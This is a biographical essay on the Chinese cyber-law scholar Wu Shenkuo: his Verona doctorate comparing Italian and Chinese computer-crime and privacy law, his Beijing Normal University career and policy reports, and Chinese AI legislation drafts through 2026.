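# Wu Shenkuo (吴沈括), cyber law scholar at Beijing Normal University

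## Legal training and first work on computer crime, 2007 to 2014

Wu Shenkuo (吴沈括) is a Chinese scholar of cyber law at Beijing Normal University. The field covers computer crime, network security, data and online platforms. He earned his doctorate at the University of Verona in Italy, then worked there on computer crime, and had won a post as associate professor in Beijing by July 2014. His known work from his years in Italy compares Italian and Chinese criminal law. Wu (2025) returned to that comparison in a book published by Ledizioni, which also published his *Studi sulla governance globale del crimine informatico*.

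### The Chinese law in outline

Articles 285 to 287 of China's Criminal Law deal with computer crime. Article 285 covers breaking into computer systems, taking data from them, unlawfully controlling them, and supplying tools for any of these acts. Article 286 covers damaging systems and data, including with viruses. Under Article 287, a person who uses a computer to commit fraud, theft or another ordinary crime is punished for the ordinary crime. Article 253-1 covers selling or unlawfully acquiring citizens' personal information.

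China has since built a set of regulatory statutes around the Criminal Law. The oldest is the Cybersecurity Law, the basic statute on network security. The national legislature adopted it in 2016, and it took effect in 2017. It places duties mainly on network operators, who must, for example, keep network logs for at least six months. The legislature amended the law in October 2025. Article 20 of the amended text commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk assessment and security supervision, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The article states policy and sets no specific duty for AI developers.

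The Data Security Law of 2021 requires data to be classified by importance and protects data that bears on national security. *Data Privacy Law in the Mainland*, Zhu's lecture slides from City University of Hong Kong, lists three grades of data, which are ordinary, important and core. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, governs how organisations may collect and use information about individuals, and requires the person's consent or one of six other legal grounds. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that offer AI-generated content to the public.

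The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's central internet and data regulator. Under Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law, it coordinates network security work, while the telecommunications authorities and the police supervise their own areas.

When Wu went to Verona in 2007, none of the regulatory statutes existed, and Article 285 banned intrusion into only three special kinds of computer system.

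### Verona

Wu came to the University of Verona in 2007 under a cooperation project, according to an article about his years in Italy that the university's magazine, Univrmagazine, published on 23 July 2014. The article called the partner only the university of Shanghai, and an earlier article in the magazine was no more specific. Shanghai has many universities, so the partner remains unidentified. His earlier degrees in China also remain unidentified, because both articles begin with his time in Verona. The 2014 article puts his comparative study at eight years, but only about seven years passed between 2007 and July 2014, and he had already returned home by then.

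His doctoral programme was called "Diritto ed economia dell'impresa. Discipline interne ed internazionali" (business law and economics, domestic and international). Banca Popolare di Verona, a local bank, paid part of his scholarship. Despite the programme's name, Wu worked in criminal law under Lorenzo Picotti, who supervised him and coordinated the programme.

Picotti had long worked on computer crime. According to the University of Verona's *Lorenzo Picotti CV* (2022), he wrote the Italian report for ComCrime, a computer crime research project that the European Commission co-financed from 1995 to 1998. In 2007 and 2008, as Wu was starting, Picotti headed a comparative project on the use of information technology to commit offences against the European Communities' finances.

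Wu told the magazine in 2014 that at Verona he had gained a systematic knowledge of Italian legal culture and, above all, learned the Italian method of research. Italian criminal lawyers usually begin by identifying the "legal interest" (*bene giuridico*), the thing of value that punishing an offence is meant to protect, and use it to decide how broadly the offence should apply. In his thesis, Wu analysed each of the Chinese provisions in this way.

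### A thesis on privacy

Wu wrote *La tutela penale della privacy nell'epoca di Internet* ("The protection of privacy by criminal law in the age of the internet", dated 2011) to help bring Italian and Chinese criminal rules on personal data closer together. Only part of it concerns computer crime in the strict sense. The first of its three chapters traces the development of the law in Italy and China. The second covers sensitive data, particularly health data. The third covers the internet and ends with a court case involving Google, which raised the question of a provider's duty to monitor its service. Throughout, Wu wanted enough punishment to protect people's data, but not so much that the threat of it would hinder lawful activity.

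The thesis covers offences such as unauthorised access because they protect privacy indirectly. Article 253-1, which the Chinese legislature added to the Criminal Law in February 2009, was the first provision to punish the abuse of personal information directly. But it covered only information that state organs, banks, hospitals, telecommunications companies and other bodies had obtained in the course of their work. A thief who took data from elsewhere might fall outside it, but could still be prosecuted under the computer crime articles.

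Wu's reading of Article 253-1 illustrates how he argues. The article names certain kinds of body and then adds "other entities", which some Chinese commentators took to mean bodies of an equivalent nature. Wu thought the phrase should cover any body that can lawfully obtain personal information, because hotels, commercial companies and website operators gather it too and the provision was meant to protect a fundamental right. He read the companion offence, the unlawful acquisition of information, narrowly. He conceded that a wide reading would protect people better, but argued that the text refers back to "the above information" and that stretching it would extend criminal liability at the defendant's expense. The two positions are hard to reconcile on policy grounds, because the wide reading of "other entities" also makes more people punishable. The wording explains the difference, since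 the legislature left the first phrase open and tied the second to the paragraph before it.

A court could convict someone of selling personal information only if it found a breach of "state provisions", and Wu found very few such provisions on personal information. The Passport Law and the Identity Card Law each bound officials to secrecy. Otherwise, much of the protection depended on voluntary codes. The Internet Society of China, a national association of internet companies, research bodies and other organisations, drew up one such code in 2002, and its signatories promised to keep users' information confidential. Wu also noted that almost no government website had a privacy policy.

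Wu also objected to Article 287, which rests on the idea that using a computer neither increases nor reduces the harm of an ordinary crime, so the existing offences are enough. He cited the long-running scholarly dispute over computer fraud as evidence that some conduct does not fit those offences, and he called for reform so that courts would not have to stretch them to the disadvantage of defendants.

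Wu's thesis analysed the 72 articles of a draft Personal Information Protection Law as if they were already in force, because he expected the draft to become law soon without substantial change. A study commission had finished the draft in 2005, and it had gone to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, in September 2008. The legislature adopted a Personal Information Protection Law only in 2021, and its contents differed from the draft. Wu found three essential rights for individuals in the draft: to learn about the processing of their information, to correct it and to have the processing stopped. Zhu counts seven in the 2021 statute, including portability, deletion and a right to an explanation. The long stretches of the thesis that depend on the draft are now a record of what Chinese reformers wanted around 2005. His chapters on the Criminal Law are less outdated, because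 they dealt with law that courts were applying at the time, although the legislature addressed personal information again in a 2015 amendment.

### Translating the Criminal Law

While a doctoral student, Wu produced the first Italian translation of China's Criminal Law. Picotti and Sergio Vinciguerra promoted the project. Vinciguerra was professor of criminal law at the University of Turin and director of *Il Diritto Penale del XXI Secolo*, a journal of the legal publisher Cedam. Wu presented the translation in the university's great hall, and the journal published it in its first issue of 2010.

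Picotti told Univrmagazine that, at the presentation, Wu explained the historical, political and cultural background of the Chinese text and the difficult choices he had made in translating it. The magazine gave no examples of those choices. In the thesis, Wu quotes passages from his translation that would confuse an Italian reader in places, but these may not be the problems he discussed in Turin.

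Under Article 30 of the Criminal Law, companies, enterprises, public service institutions, state organs and associations can all commit crimes. Chinese has a single noun for all of them, *danwei* (单位), usually translated into English as "unit" or "work unit". Wu translated it into Italian as *ente*, "entity", a normal term in Italian law. The word reads smoothly but hides how Chinese the concept is. CSET's translation of the Cybersecurity Law uses "work units" and prints the Chinese characters beside it.

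The two custodial penalties in Article 285 are also awkward to translate. Wu rendered them as *reclusione* and *arresto*. Both are Italian penalties, but Italian law reserves *arresto* for a lower class of offence, the *contravvenzioni*. In the Chinese text the two are alternatives for the same crime, so an Italian lawyer has to disregard the usual legal meaning of *arresto*.

Several of the Chinese offences apply only where "the circumstances are grave", and Wu left the phrase as vague in Italian as it is in Chinese. Such a phrase would draw objections in Italy, where constitutional law requires criminal offences to be precise. In the thesis, Wu had to explain it with examples, such as a large quantity of data, a large number of systems or repeated offending.

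### The research grant and the conference of May 2012

After his doctorate, Wu stayed on with a research grant (*assegno di ricerca*) and kept working with Picotti. A 2014 article in Univrmagazine does not date the grant, but he held it in the spring of 2012. According to the article, he also wrote a comparative study of the legal problems of internet use, which came out as a monograph in the series of Verona's Department of Legal Sciences and which he presented at a conference in May 2012. The article does not give the book's title or link it to his thesis, but their subjects overlap, and the book may be a version of the thesis.

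Univrmagazine announced the conference for Monday 7 May under the title "Il diritto nella società di internet: spunti per una comparazione tra Italia e Cina" (law in the internet society, with pointers for a comparison between Italy and China). Verona's lawyers held it jointly with the law faculty of Tsinghua University in Beijing, in collaboration with the Chinese consulate general in Milan and the Verona bar association. The University of Verona's programme lists Picotti and Li Xiaowu, who was in charge of international relations at the Tsinghua faculty, as the speakers in the criminal law session. Wu and Ivan Salvadori, another research grant holder, had shorter contributions. Wu's e-mail address is one of the two given for registration and enquiries, so he probably helped organise the conference.

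Picotti later told Univrmagazine that working with a Chinese doctoral student meant exporting the Italian model, including the role it gives to fundamental rights and European law. He said it also let the Italians follow a legal system that was changing fast, with a reform of criminal procedure and new interpretive instructions from the Supreme People's Court during Wu's years in Verona. He saw much in common between the two systems and named computer crime and online privacy as good examples.

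### Unauthorised access in the two countries

In his thesis, Wu separately analyses the Italian and Chinese provisions on the simplest computer crime, accessing a system without permission. His two accounts differ on almost every element a prosecutor has to prove.

Italy's parliament added Article 615-ter to the criminal code in 1993. It punishes anyone who enters another person's computer system without right, whoever the owner is, and anyone who has permission to enter but stays beyond the limits the owner has set. Italian lawyers think of the system as a "computer home", an extension of the private dwelling, which explains the article's one special condition, that security measures must protect the system. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, held in 2000 that these measures serve to make the owner's refusal plain, whether or not they could keep a determined intruder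 out. According to Wu, a single password is enough. Such measures also make it easier to prove that the intruder knew what he was doing. The prosecutor does not have to show that he read anything or disrupted the system. Wu agreed with those scholars, including Picotti, who thought it excessive to criminalize access alone.

Penalties are heavier if, for example, the intruder is a public official or the system's operator, if he destroys data, or if the system serves defence, public order, health or another public interest. In those cases the authorities can also prosecute without a complaint from the victim.

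Chinese law, by contrast, began by protecting only systems dedicated to state affairs, national defence or advanced technology, under the first paragraph of Article 285. Entering one of these systems in breach of state provisions, either without authorisation or by exceeding it, is enough for a sentence of up to three years in prison. The paragraph does not require the system to have passwords or other security measures. It did not cover any other computers, a gap that Wu called evident.

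In 2009 the legislature closed part of the gap by adding a second paragraph, which covers all other systems but requires the prosecutor to prove much more. The defendant must have broken in or used other technical means, and thereby obtained data from the system or taken unlawful control of it, and the circumstances must be grave. The maximum sentence is again three years, or seven if the circumstances are particularly grave.

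Suppose that a former employee of a private accountancy firm tries her old password, finds that it still works and logs off. In Italy she has committed the offence under Article 615-ter, and the firm can file a complaint. In China Article 285 does not apply, because the firm's computers are not among the three special kinds and she has neither taken data nor gained control of anything. If she downloads the client list, the second paragraph of Article 285 can apply, depending on whether the circumstances were grave. Now suppose that she finds a ministry's server left open to the internet without any protection. She commits the offence in the Chinese first paragraph as soon as she knowingly enters the server, but Article 615-ter does not apply because there is no barrier, even though Italian law treats intrusion into public systems as more serious.

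Chinese scholars disagreed about what the new data offence protected. Wu held that it protected the confidentiality of data in a computer system, which he considered a new legal interest in Chinese law, and so did not cover systems holding only public-domain data. Others, such as Pi Yong, thought it protected the security of the system and its data. On that view, it is harder to justify excluding systems that hold only public data.

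A third paragraph, also of 2009, deals with people who supply the tools. Wu distinguished programs that can only be used for intrusion or unlawful control, where supplying them is enough, from programs that also have legitimate uses, where the supplier must know that the other person is using them for an illicit end. He added that the user's own conduct need not amount to a crime, though some Chinese authors insisted that it must. On Wu's reading, a supplier could go to prison for helping someone who had done nothing punishable, if the circumstances of the supply were grave. This is surprisingly severe for a writer who resisted loose readings elsewhere in the same chapter.

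The first two paragraphs of Article 285 also require a breach of "state provisions", which Article 96 of the Criminal Law limits to acts of the national legislature and the State Council, China's central government. The Cybersecurity Law now contains such a provision. Article 29 of the amended text, in CSET's translation, prohibits illegal intrusion into another's network, whoever owns it and whatever it holds. The former employee of the accountancy firm would therefore break Chinese law today by logging in, though she would still commit no crime under Article 285.

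## Posts at Beijing Normal University and work for public bodies, from 2014

Univrmagazine reported on 23 July 2014 that Wu had won a competition for a post as associate professor at Beijing Normal University, but did not say when. It called the competition a *concorso*, the formal public contest through which Italian universities fill posts, though the Chinese procedure may have been quite different. Picotti ended his comment by calling his former student "PhD Wu" and then correcting himself to "Prof. Wu".

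According to the magazine, Wu was the first scholar in the university's history to reach this rank without having been an assistant professor there. The claim comes from Verona, where Donata Gottardi, the director of the Department of Legal Sciences, called the appointment a source of pride and proof that her department was truly international. It is hard to believe literally, because Beijing Normal University dates from 1902 and Chinese universities often recruit established scholars from elsewhere straight into senior posts. The magazine may have meant that nobody had entered at this level so soon after a doctorate, which would still be notable. Wu's thesis is dated 2011.

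The magazine did not name the department, which could have been the Law School or the College for Criminal Law Science. The College marked its twentieth anniversary in August 2025 at a forum it hosted with the Law School, according to Beijing Normal University Law School's *16th Contemporary Criminal Justice Forum and 2nd BNU Foreign-related Legal Forum Convene* (2025), so it already existed in 2014. A specialist in computer crime would have suited the College at least as well as the Law School.

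Beijing Normal University Law School and the College now overlap. The Law School's yearbook for 2024 puts the College's name in brackets after the school's own in a list of conference hosts, and gives one professor, Huang Feng, both affiliations. Whichever unit hired Wu in 2014, the yearbook lists his articles and research projects with those of the Law School's teachers.

No dated source shows that Wu became a full professor or began to supervise doctoral students. He led two research projects in 2024, but this does not establish his rank, because associate professors at the school also lead projects. One of them, Guo Ye, had a key project of the National Social Science Fund that year. Wu's teaching is also poorly documented. The school offered 309 courses to 1,547 students in 2024, but the yearbook does not show who taught each course. Wu is not among the leaders it lists for 21 projects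 to develop or reform courses.

Others at the law school also had links with Italy. In April 2024 the Italian embassy in Beijing presented a new Chinese translation of Italy's Criminal Code, and Huang Feng and his colleague Yang Chao attended as its translators. Wu had translated China's Criminal Code into Italian 14 years earlier. In June 2024 the school held a China-Italy dialogue on AI governance, a seminar at which Italian experts met its teachers of AI law. Wu would have been an obvious participant, but the school does not name the speakers.

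Gottardi promised in 2014 that her department would keep building networks of this kind. In 2024, the Beijing school signed or renewed agreements with five Italian institutions: Sassari, Calabria, Roma Tre, Macerata and Luiss. Verona was not among them, though an older agreement may still have been in force.

### Research centres and outside titles

Three further titles for Wu lack a dated source from the body concerned:

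- deputy director of the research centre of the Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会研究中心副主任)
- executive director of an international centre for the rule of law online (网络法治国际中心执行主任)
- an advisory post on cybercrime at the United Nations

They may well be accurate, but for now they are unconfirmed, and so are their dates.

The Internet Society of China would be a natural place for Wu. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the association, which dates from 2001. It represents the industry to the government and tells the industry what the government expects, often through voluntary codes like the one on privacy that Wu discussed in his thesis. It cannot make laws or punish. A deputy director of its research centre would therefore hold a post in a ministry-supervised association and would not be a government official.

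The centre for the rule of law online is harder to identify, because the university has many research centres with similar names. Beijing Normal University Law School founded three in 2024, for digital law, family law and foreign-related law, to bring together staff from different fields and prepare bids for large projects. Older centres study the prosecution of minors, crime by entrepreneurs and counter-terrorism law. The Digital Law Research Centre (数字法学研究中心) is the closest to Wu's field, but the yearbook does not connect him with it, and the centre in his unconfirmed title has a different name. Without a source linking the two, they are best treated as separate bodies.

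The Law School has institutional ties with the United Nations. In August 2024 the school held a conference on the financing of terrorism with the executive directorate of the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee. The August 2025 forum dealt with the UN convention on cybercrime and how Chinese criminal law should respond to it. A scholar can speak at such events, or help to organise them, without holding a UN post. Wu was not the school's only specialist on the convention. Li Yi wrote a report on the draft's "production order", a power to compel a person or company to hand over electronic data, and the Cyberspace Administration of China adopted the report in 2024.

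Titles like these can also mean very different things. In the yearbook's one clear example of an official appointment, Zhang Lei, a professor at the school, was seconded to the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecuting body, as deputy head of its ninth department, with an office and duties there. Membership of an expert pool is a much looser tie, since a ministry or court may list many scholars and consult only a few. A title in a newspaper byline is weaker evidence still, because the paper usually prints what the contributor supplies. No source shows Wu holding a post like Zhang's, and no court, procuratorate or standards body has confirmed any role for him.

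### A report on American data policy

Wu's best documented advice to a public body is a report on the change in American policy on cross-border data, with proposals for a response (美国数据跨境政策转变及对策建议). He wrote it with Liang Yingxiu, the dean of the Law School, and did not need a title to do so. According to Beijing Normal University Law School, the bureau for the rule of law online (网络法治局) adopted the report in 2024. The bureau belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which shares its staff with a Communist Party office, and the yearbook uses the Party office's name.

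The yearbook gives only the title of the report on this change. For years the United States had pressed in trade talks for data to move freely across borders, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for such rules at the World Trade Organization. In February 2024 President Biden signed an order to restrict the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk to "countries of concern", including China. A Chinese regulator had reason to want an explanation, because the order could cut Chinese companies off from American data and weakened a standard American complaint about China's own controls.

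The Administration is responsible for those controls. A company that wants to send important data abroad, or personal information about a large number of people, must first pass a security assessment by the Administration. For smaller amounts of personal information, it can sign a standard contract with the recipient or obtain a certificate. On 22 March 2024 the Administration relaxed the system, in part by exempting most companies that send abroad the non-sensitive personal information of fewer than 100,000 people a year.

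There is not enough evidence to connect the report with this reform. The yearbook gives no month for the report, so the bureau may have received it before or after 22 March. The report was also about American policy, and its proposals may have concerned diplomacy or trade talks rather than the Chinese rules.

The school counts a report or expert opinion as "adopted" (采纳) when a state body of at least bureau rank or a national research institution takes it up, which could mean anything from summarizing it in an internal briefing to changing a rule. Universities have a reason to interpret the term generously, since adopted reports count as achievements. The school claims 24 adoptions for 2024, although its table has 27 rows.

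The other rows show that this work is ordinary for Chinese law professors. Twelve of the reports went to the China Law Society, the official national association of lawyers and legal scholars, and two went to the internal reference service of the *People's Daily*. Wang Xiumei alone wrote six, including one on the American demand that TikTok be sold and one on the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company. Wu appears in the table once, as the second of two authors, so it is impossible to tell how much of that report he wrote.

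Some of Wu's colleagues worked more directly on legal texts. Lin Yanqin assessed the legal risks of a draft revision of the marriage registration regulations for the Ministry of Civil Affairs, and He Ting wrote an experts' draft for the Supreme People's Procuratorate on handling cases of sexual abuse of minors. A reader could compare papers like these with the final rules and look for borrowed wording. Wu's report can't be checked this way, and there is no documented case of him changing the wording of a Chinese law or regulation.

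In February 2024 Wu also published an article on the governance of cross-border data in *Zhongguo Wangxin* (中国网信), the Administration's magazine.

### Research for the state on AI governance

The two projects Wu led in 2024 also served policymakers. One studied trends in the international governance of AI and how China should respond (人工智能国际治理动向及对策建议研究). It was one of seven projects the school won that year under a National Social Science Fund scheme for leading think tanks. The school gives these the same standing as projects from a ministry or province.

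The second was an annual project of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the only one from that body among the 26 projects on the school's list. Its title was "Effectively raising our country's influence and discourse power in the international governance of AI" (有效提升我国在人工智能国际治理领域的影响力和话语权). "Discourse power" (话语权) is a common term in Chinese policy writing for the ability to set the terms of a debate and be listened to. The goal is given in the title, and the researcher's task is to work out the means. This is normal for commissioned policy research, but it makes the project a poor guide to Wu's own views on AI governance.

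The sums were probably modest. According to Beijing Normal University Law School, its teachers won 30 government-funded projects in 2024, worth 2.84 million yuan, an average of about 95,000 yuan each. The school does not break the figure down by project. It earned another 5.48 million yuan from 34 projects commissioned by outside clients, but it does not name the people who led those projects.

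## Publications and the move from cybercrime to data and AI law

Wu, who had translated criminal statutes in Verona, continued to publish on cybercrime after he took up data and AI law. Personal data was already the subject of his thesis, dated 2011, which treated computer crime largely as one threat to privacy. In 2024 he published his article on cross-border data, co-wrote the report on American data policy and led both AI projects. He then published two books on cybercrime with Ledizioni, a Milan publisher. *Studi sulla governance globale del crimine informatico* ("Studies on the global governance of cybercrime") (Wu 2024) came out that December, and *Comparative Studies on Cybercrime Repression in Italy and China* followed in February 2025.

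It is unclear whether Wu has explained the change, so the main evidence is the order of his publications, and any motive is an inference. Little is known of what he published between the 2012 monograph and the February 2024 article. He probably wrote a good deal in those years, when China adopted the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. He could have turned to regulatory law at any point in that period.

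The two books may not reflect his research at the time they appeared. Academic books can take years to publish, and titles beginning "Studi" or "Studies" often belong to collections of earlier essays. Ledizioni does not describe either book as a new edition or a collection, so how much of the research was new is unclear.

### Cybercrime across borders

The 161-page Italian book covers international and regional efforts against cybercrime, including those of the United Nations, the European Union and Interpol. According to Ledizioni, Wu focuses particularly on the debate over a UN convention and on the protection of privacy and personal data.

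States already had one treaty on the subject, the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Italy is a party to it, but China is not. One of China's objections is that the convention lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if a person with lawful authority over the data agrees. China, like Russia, regards this as a breach of sovereignty and preferred a new treaty negotiated at the United Nations.

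Negotiators agreed on the text of a UN convention in August 2024. It requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not the offender used a computer. Supporters pointed out that evidence of murder or fraud is now often on a phone or server. Human rights organisations objected that some governments punish criticism of the state with sentences of that length, and could use the convention to pursue critics abroad.

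The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, the same month Ledizioni published the book. The publisher's description still refers to a debate about "a" UN convention, so Wu probably finished writing before the vote. His position in that debate is not clear from the description.

Cybercrime and data law overlap on this question of evidence. Under the Data Security Law, an organisation in China may not give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without approval from the Chinese authorities. If an Italian prosecutor asks a company in Shanghai for a suspect's account records, the company has to consider Chinese data law before it can answer, even though the case concerns an Italian crime. A specialist in international cybercrime would therefore have had to study cross-border data even if he didn't intend to change fields.

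### Offences in Italy and China

In the 184-page English book, Wu compares how the law developed in Italy and China, their principles of criminal liability and their legislative techniques. Ledizioni's description highlights data integrity, corporate liability, and the distinction between abstract and concrete danger offences. The description gives no conclusions, but Italian and Chinese law differ considerably on all three topics.

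Data integrity means that nobody has altered or deleted data without permission. Italy's criminal code punishes a person who destroys or changes someone else's data, even if the loss is small. Article 286 of China's Criminal Law applies only if the consequences are serious. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate set thresholds for seriousness, such as interfering with data on at least 20 computer systems or causing a loss of at least 10,000 yuan. An employee who deletes a colleague's project files has therefore committed an offence in Italy, but in China that may depend on how much the company has to spend to recover them.

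A danger offence allows the state to punish conduct before it does any harm. For an offence of concrete danger, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant actually put something at risk. For an offence of abstract danger, the legislature has already decided that the conduct is generally dangerous, so the court does not ask whether it was dangerous in that case.

For example, a person in Italy who obtains or keeps malicious software in order to damage computer systems commits an offence even if he never releases it. The Chinese offence of making or spreading viruses, also in Article 286, applies only if the virus interferes with the normal operation of computer systems and has serious consequences. A programmer who writes a virus, intends to use it and keeps it on his own laptop could therefore be prosecuted in Italy but would not yet have committed the Chinese offence.

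The argument for abstract danger offences is that a virus can spread worldwide within hours, so by the time a prosecutor can prove harm, it is too late to prevent it. Such offences are also much easier to prove. The main objection is that they can punish someone who endangered nobody, which is a problem in Italy, where constitutional doctrine requires an offence to harm or endanger a legal interest. Wu objected in his thesis to criminalizing access alone, which suggests that in 2011 he was wary of punishing people so early, though he may have changed his mind by 2025.

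The thesis would have needed most revision on corporate liability. When Wu wrote it, Chinese courts could convict only individuals, not companies, of the offences in Articles 285 and 286. The legislature changed this in 2015, and courts can now fine the company as well as punish the managers and employees responsible. Italy extended corporate liability to computer crime in 2008, but an Italian company can defend itself by showing that it had adopted and properly applied a system of internal controls before the offence. The Chinese Criminal Law has no general defence of this kind.

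### From criminal law to regulation

The 2015 amendment may also explain why a criminal lawyer would turn to regulatory law. It added Article 286-1, which makes it a crime for an internet service provider to neglect its duties to manage network security and refuse a regulator's order to correct the failure, if this causes a serious result such as a major leak of users' information. Those duties are set out in other statutes and regulations, including the Cybersecurity Law, which a lawyer must know to advise a provider on Article 286-1.

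Wu's thesis had already covered providers' duties and the shortage of "state provisions" on personal information. The 2016 and 2021 statutes supplied many such provisions. He seems to have kept working on the same questions while much of the law on them moved out of the Criminal Law.

This explanation works less well for AI, because neither of his 2024 projects has an obvious connection with criminal law. State demand is a simpler explanation, since both projects had public funding and scholars everywhere tend to apply for available money. The title of one project also closely resembled that of his report on American data policy.

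Chinese AI law also borrows heavily from data law, so the change required less new learning than it might seem. The borrowing is clear in the first of two drafts of a general AI law written by scholars.

### The scholars' drafts

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, wrote a model law on artificial intelligence in August 2023. DigiChina published an English translation as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The translation credits the group as a whole, and it is not known whether Wu belonged to it.

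The Model Law would create a National AI Office and a "negative list" of AI products and services. A company would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, but would only have to file information with the authorities for anything else. The Office would draw up the list based on how important a product or service is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it or obtained it illegally. The drafters adapted this test from data law, where the Data Security Law uses almost the same one to grade data for protection.

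The test does not fit AI perfectly. The main danger to a database comes from outsiders who steal or corrupt its contents, but an AI system can cause harm while working exactly as its owner intends, as when a recruitment program rejects qualified women. Other parts of the Model Law address such cases through rules on fairness and a right to an explanation, but these would not by themselves put the program on the negative list.

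Applicants for a permit would have to be legal persons established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. Other requirements would include a system for ethics review, staff with expertise in human supervision and an emergency plan. According to DigiChina, the Office would normally have 45 days to decide on a complete application and could extend this by ten. It could suspend a permit after a major security incident, and revoke it if the company failed to correct the problem or had another incident.

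Requiring a permit before development gives the state a chance to stop a dangerous system before anyone builds it. But the regulator then has to judge a product that does not yet exist, largely from the applicant's own documents. The Model Law would partly address this by requiring a company to apply again if technical improvements or a new group of users changed the risks. A developer that updates its product every few weeks could therefore have to apply many times.

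The second draft dates from March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists a drafting group of seven people from six universities and a research academy for information and communications technology. The group did not include Wu or anyone else from Beijing Normal University.

This draft has a long chapter on promoting the industry. Its most contentious article would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to mark the source conspicuously, which is manageable for a few databases, but it is hard to see how this would work for a model trained on millions of web pages. Authors might also dispute whether a model that writes novels has a different purpose from the novels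 it was trained on.

Under the next chapter, users whose interests an AI service may significantly affect could ask for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and have the provider make the decision again with a human involved. The drafters again started from data law. The Personal Information Protection Law already gives individuals the first two rights against automated decisions that use their personal information, and Zhang and colleagues would extend these to organisations and add the third.

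Neither text is a reliable forecast of what the legislature will do. Wu had already been wrong once, in his thesis, about the draft Personal Information Protection Law.

### Chinese AI legislation in 2026

China still has no general AI law. The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but had not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's guide for lawyers, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The State Council also promised in its 2026 legislative plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster progress on the law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

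Meanwhile, regulators have issued separate rules for particular uses of AI, with the Interim Measures on generative AI as an early example. Legal 500 calls this the "small-incision" approach and lists rules from 2026 on AI agents, companion services that imitate people, and the labelling of AI-generated content. The rules on companion services took effect in July. The Cyberspace Administration of China uses the term "small, quick and nimble" (小快灵) legislation in *E法同行 向上向海｜立法有民意，反诈护民生，智能当向善*, its article of 25 November 2026 about a legal publicity event in Shanghai. The article treats the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law and the data security duties of generative AI providers as part of the same legal foundation. The courts are also adapting existing law. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how to try disputes involving AI, and a Shanghai court decided the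 city's first case about using AI to copy a person's voice.

Wu's views on the Interim Measures and on a general AI law are unclear. His 2024 projects do not clarify them, since a scholar who wants China to have more influence over international AI rules could favour either a single statute or many small ones at home.

Other Chinese scholars disagree about what form the law should take. Yao Xu of Fudan University, in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), recommends "moving fast in small steps". Yao points out that the wider effects of something new may take about ten years to become visible. Legislators will be late if they wait that long, but will have to guess if they write a complete code now. With small steps, however, a company may have to comply with several overlapping sets of rules, each with its own definitions.

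The legislature's staff also appear to want to avoid a uniform set of rules. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported in April on an academic journal article about the future law by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. Wang's views did not commit the legislature.

Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University is more concerned with how a general law should classify AI systems. In *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), Sun (2026) argues that legislators should not begin with a list of risks. He divides the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng* (智能), into its two characters. *Neng* is what a system can do, how fast and how well. *Zhi* is its capacity to understand, explain, judge and correct itself. He thinks many feared risks arise when a system with a lot of *neng* and too little *zhi*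 does a job that requires both. An autonomous model that cannot explain itself may be harmless in a video game but unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

Sun would therefore match the rules to the system's abilities, its judgement and its task. In courts and schools, human judgement would come before efficiency. In medicine, driving and military uses, systems would have to meet strict standards for both ability and judgement. Finance and public administration would need audits and protection against discrimination. Media and industry could put efficiency first as long as they respected copyright, accuracy and workers' rights.

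Sun thinks the European Union's AI Act pays too much attention to where people use a system and too little to what the system is like. The same criticism would apply to the Model Law's negative list, which ranks products by importance and potential harm. But Sun's own four groups are fields of use, so in practice his law might look more like the European one than he suggests. He also concedes that nobody can observe judgement directly. Regulators would have to infer it from how well a system reasons, explains, applies knowledge to new areas and corrects itself, and he does not say what score would make a system fit for a courtroom or a hospital.
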